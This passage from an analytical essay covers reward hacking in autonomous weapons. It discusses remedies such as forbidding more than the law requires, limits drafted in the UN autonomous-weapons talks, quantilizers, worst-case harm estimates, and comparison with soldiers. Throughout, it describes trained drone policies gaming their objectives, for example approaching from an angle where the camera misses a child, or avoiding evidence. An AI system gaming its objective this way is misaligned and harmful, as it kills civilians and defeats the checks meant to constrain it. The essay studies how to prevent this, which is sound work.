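| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Real training doesn't draw candidates independently, but it also moves towards whatever scores well. If engineers validate a policy and then train it for ten times as long, they have to validate it again.

### Forbidding more than the law does

If the tests cannot tell the two buses apart, designers can forbid attacks on both. This rules out some lawful attacks so that fewer unlawful ones remain possible.

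Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a modest form of this, which they call minimally just AI. Their weapon would not attack things that a machine can recognise as protected, such as a red cross emblem or a sign of surrender, but it would not try to make every moral judgement itself. It would forgo some lawful attacks, for instance on an ammunition lorry whose crew had painted a red cross on it. That loss is small, but the restraint also covers few cases. It would not protect the children in the school yard, because they carry no emblem.

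States have discussed broader limits at the United Nations, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible international instrument. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, would have had states limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. It would also have confined these weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects, and barred them from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention.

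Limits on duration, area and engagements are harder to exploit than tests that rely on the drone's camera, as the table of loopholes shows. A drone can learn to approach from an angle at which its camera misses a child, but it cannot slow its clock or create extra missiles. Its position readings are usually reliable too, although an enemy can jam or falsify satellite signals. These limits cap the harm done when the other tests fail, though they don't identify civilians. If no attack in the area could kill more than 20 people, a drone limited to three engagements can kill at most 60, whatever its policy has learned.

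The Red Cross wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays military, unlike the bus, so the weapon is much less likely to strike a target that has become civilian. The rule would forbid some lawful attacks on bridges, and it would not prevent classification errors, such as mistaking a water tanker for a launcher.

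According to the Red Cross's position paper on autonomous weapons, armed forces already follow something close to these limits. They generally use such weapons only against military objects, and mostly where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Almost all these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene. But the paper describes growing military interest in offensive weapons and in a wider range of targets.

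The limits had weakened by the time states agreed on a text. The July 2026 draft dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature. In August the Red Cross proposed restoring it and banning autonomous weapons that people trigger or that have people as their target profile. The experts adopted a final report on the night of 4 to 5 September. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and that the final version removed references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration and area among the cuts, but this is only weak evidence that they survived.

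The text is non-binding, as The Straits Times reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. That conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). As of December 2026, therefore, no treaty obliges states to accept these broader limits.

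Rules of this kind can also change what the enemy does. If drones may not fire near houses, an enemy has a reason to park its launchers there, even though using civilians as shields is unlawful. A commander might then attack the launchers with a less precise weapon, or leave them to fire at a town. Counting only the lawful attacks that the drone forgoes would miss any harm that results.

### Optimising less

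Since the danger grows with optimisation, designers could also stop looking for the best policy. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as a possible alternative. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those that trained human operators would draw up, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

With $q$ at 10%, the drone draws from a tenth of the plans, so each of them becomes at most ten times as likely as before. In general,

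$$\Pr(\text{remainder}) \le \frac{\Pr_{\text{base}}(\text{remainder})}{q}$$

If one in 1,000 human plans belongs to the remainder, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1% when $q$ is 10% and at most 10% when $q$ is 1%. When $q$ is 0.1%, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Unlike any encoded test, the bound holds even if no one has described the loophole.

A quantilizer depends on its base distribution, however. If the operators it is based on often attack unlawfully, it may do so even more often. Even with a 1% chance of an unlawful plan per mission, a campaign of 100 missions could include one on average. A quantilizer's random choices are also as hard to explain as those made under an average limit.

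Quantilization may make a weapon much less effective in combat. A quantilizer based on pilots' usual manoeuvres would rarely choose anything as unfamiliar as the X-62A agent's way of turning left, yet finding tactics that people miss is one reason to train such agents. An enemy would not have to accept the same limit. The method is easier to justify for choosing targets than for dodging a missile, because an unusual evasive manoeuvre endangers few civilians. Designers could use it for targeting alone, if they can keep the two tasks separate.

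### Assuming the worst

Another remedy changes the estimate of harm. Let $S(o)$ be all the situations that fit what the drone has observed, $o$, and let $h(s)$ be the expected harm of an attack in situation $s$. The drone then uses the highest value:

$$h_{\max}(o) = \max_{s \in S(o)} h(s)$$

The worst-case estimate of expected harm is never too low if the true situation is among those the drone evaluates. An attack that passes a proportionality limit with this estimate would also pass with the true expected harm, as long as the advantage is not overestimated.

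The method, like assuming that the usual number of people are behind the school wall, gives the drone an incentive to look there. A wider range of possibilities can only raise the estimate, so the drone has to narrow the range before it can fire.

In a town, a limit on worst-case harm may stop the drone from firing almost anywhere. A block of flats could be full at any hour, and the camera can't see through its walls. Suppose an attack beside it would cause 0.5 deaths in expectation but 15 in the worst case. The drone must hold fire, although proportionality concerns expected harm and might permit the attack. An enemy could also protect a launcher by parking it beside an empty school.

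Designers can soften the rule by leaving out very unlikely situations, but the policy may then exploit one of those situations. They can also fail to think of a situation, such as displaced people sheltering in the school. The calculation still assumes that the observation is correct. If the system wrongly reports a clear view of an empty yard, $S(o)$ will exclude the situations in which children are there.

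### Comparing weapons with soldiers

If, as Arkin argues, a weapon need only make fewer mistakes than human soldiers, most of these remedies would look excessive. Soldiers can also get around their rules, for example by choosing not to look behind a wall or by describing a doubtful target in words that satisfy the rules of engagement. The law doesn't require perfect foresight from commanders, so it would be odd to require a machine's objective to rule out every unlawful solution.

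A newer definition of reward hacking puts this comparison into mathematical form. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues observe that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong in some respect. Their definition starts from a reference policy, which for the drone could be the behaviour of trained operators, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets it out, the proxy is hackable if the policy that is best for it does worse than the reference:

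$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

By this definition, a weapon's reward can be unhackable even if the weapon has a remainder and occasionally uses it, as long as the weapon does at least as well as the operators overall. This standard is more useful for deciding whether to replace one weapon with another, because no available option is perfect.

A formulation does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The legal standard may excuse honest errors, but it gives little excuse for a known pattern of avoiding evidence.

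The comparison also requires a count of unlawful attacks from a source other than the weapon. Suppose human crews carry out 12 unlawful attacks in every 1,000 and the records show nine of them, while drones carry out 15 and the records show three. The drones carry out more unlawful attacks than the crews, but the records show only a third as many. The investigation of airstrikes in northern Iraq suggests that records can be wrong by much more than this. Investigators would have to visit the sites and compare missions of equal difficulty, since drones that patrol deserts will kill fewer civilians than soldiers who fight in cities.

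A loophole in a trained policy, like a labelling error, affects every drone that runs the policy. But once investigators find it, engineers can correct the whole fleet with one update, whereas an army cannot correct all its soldiers' habits at once.
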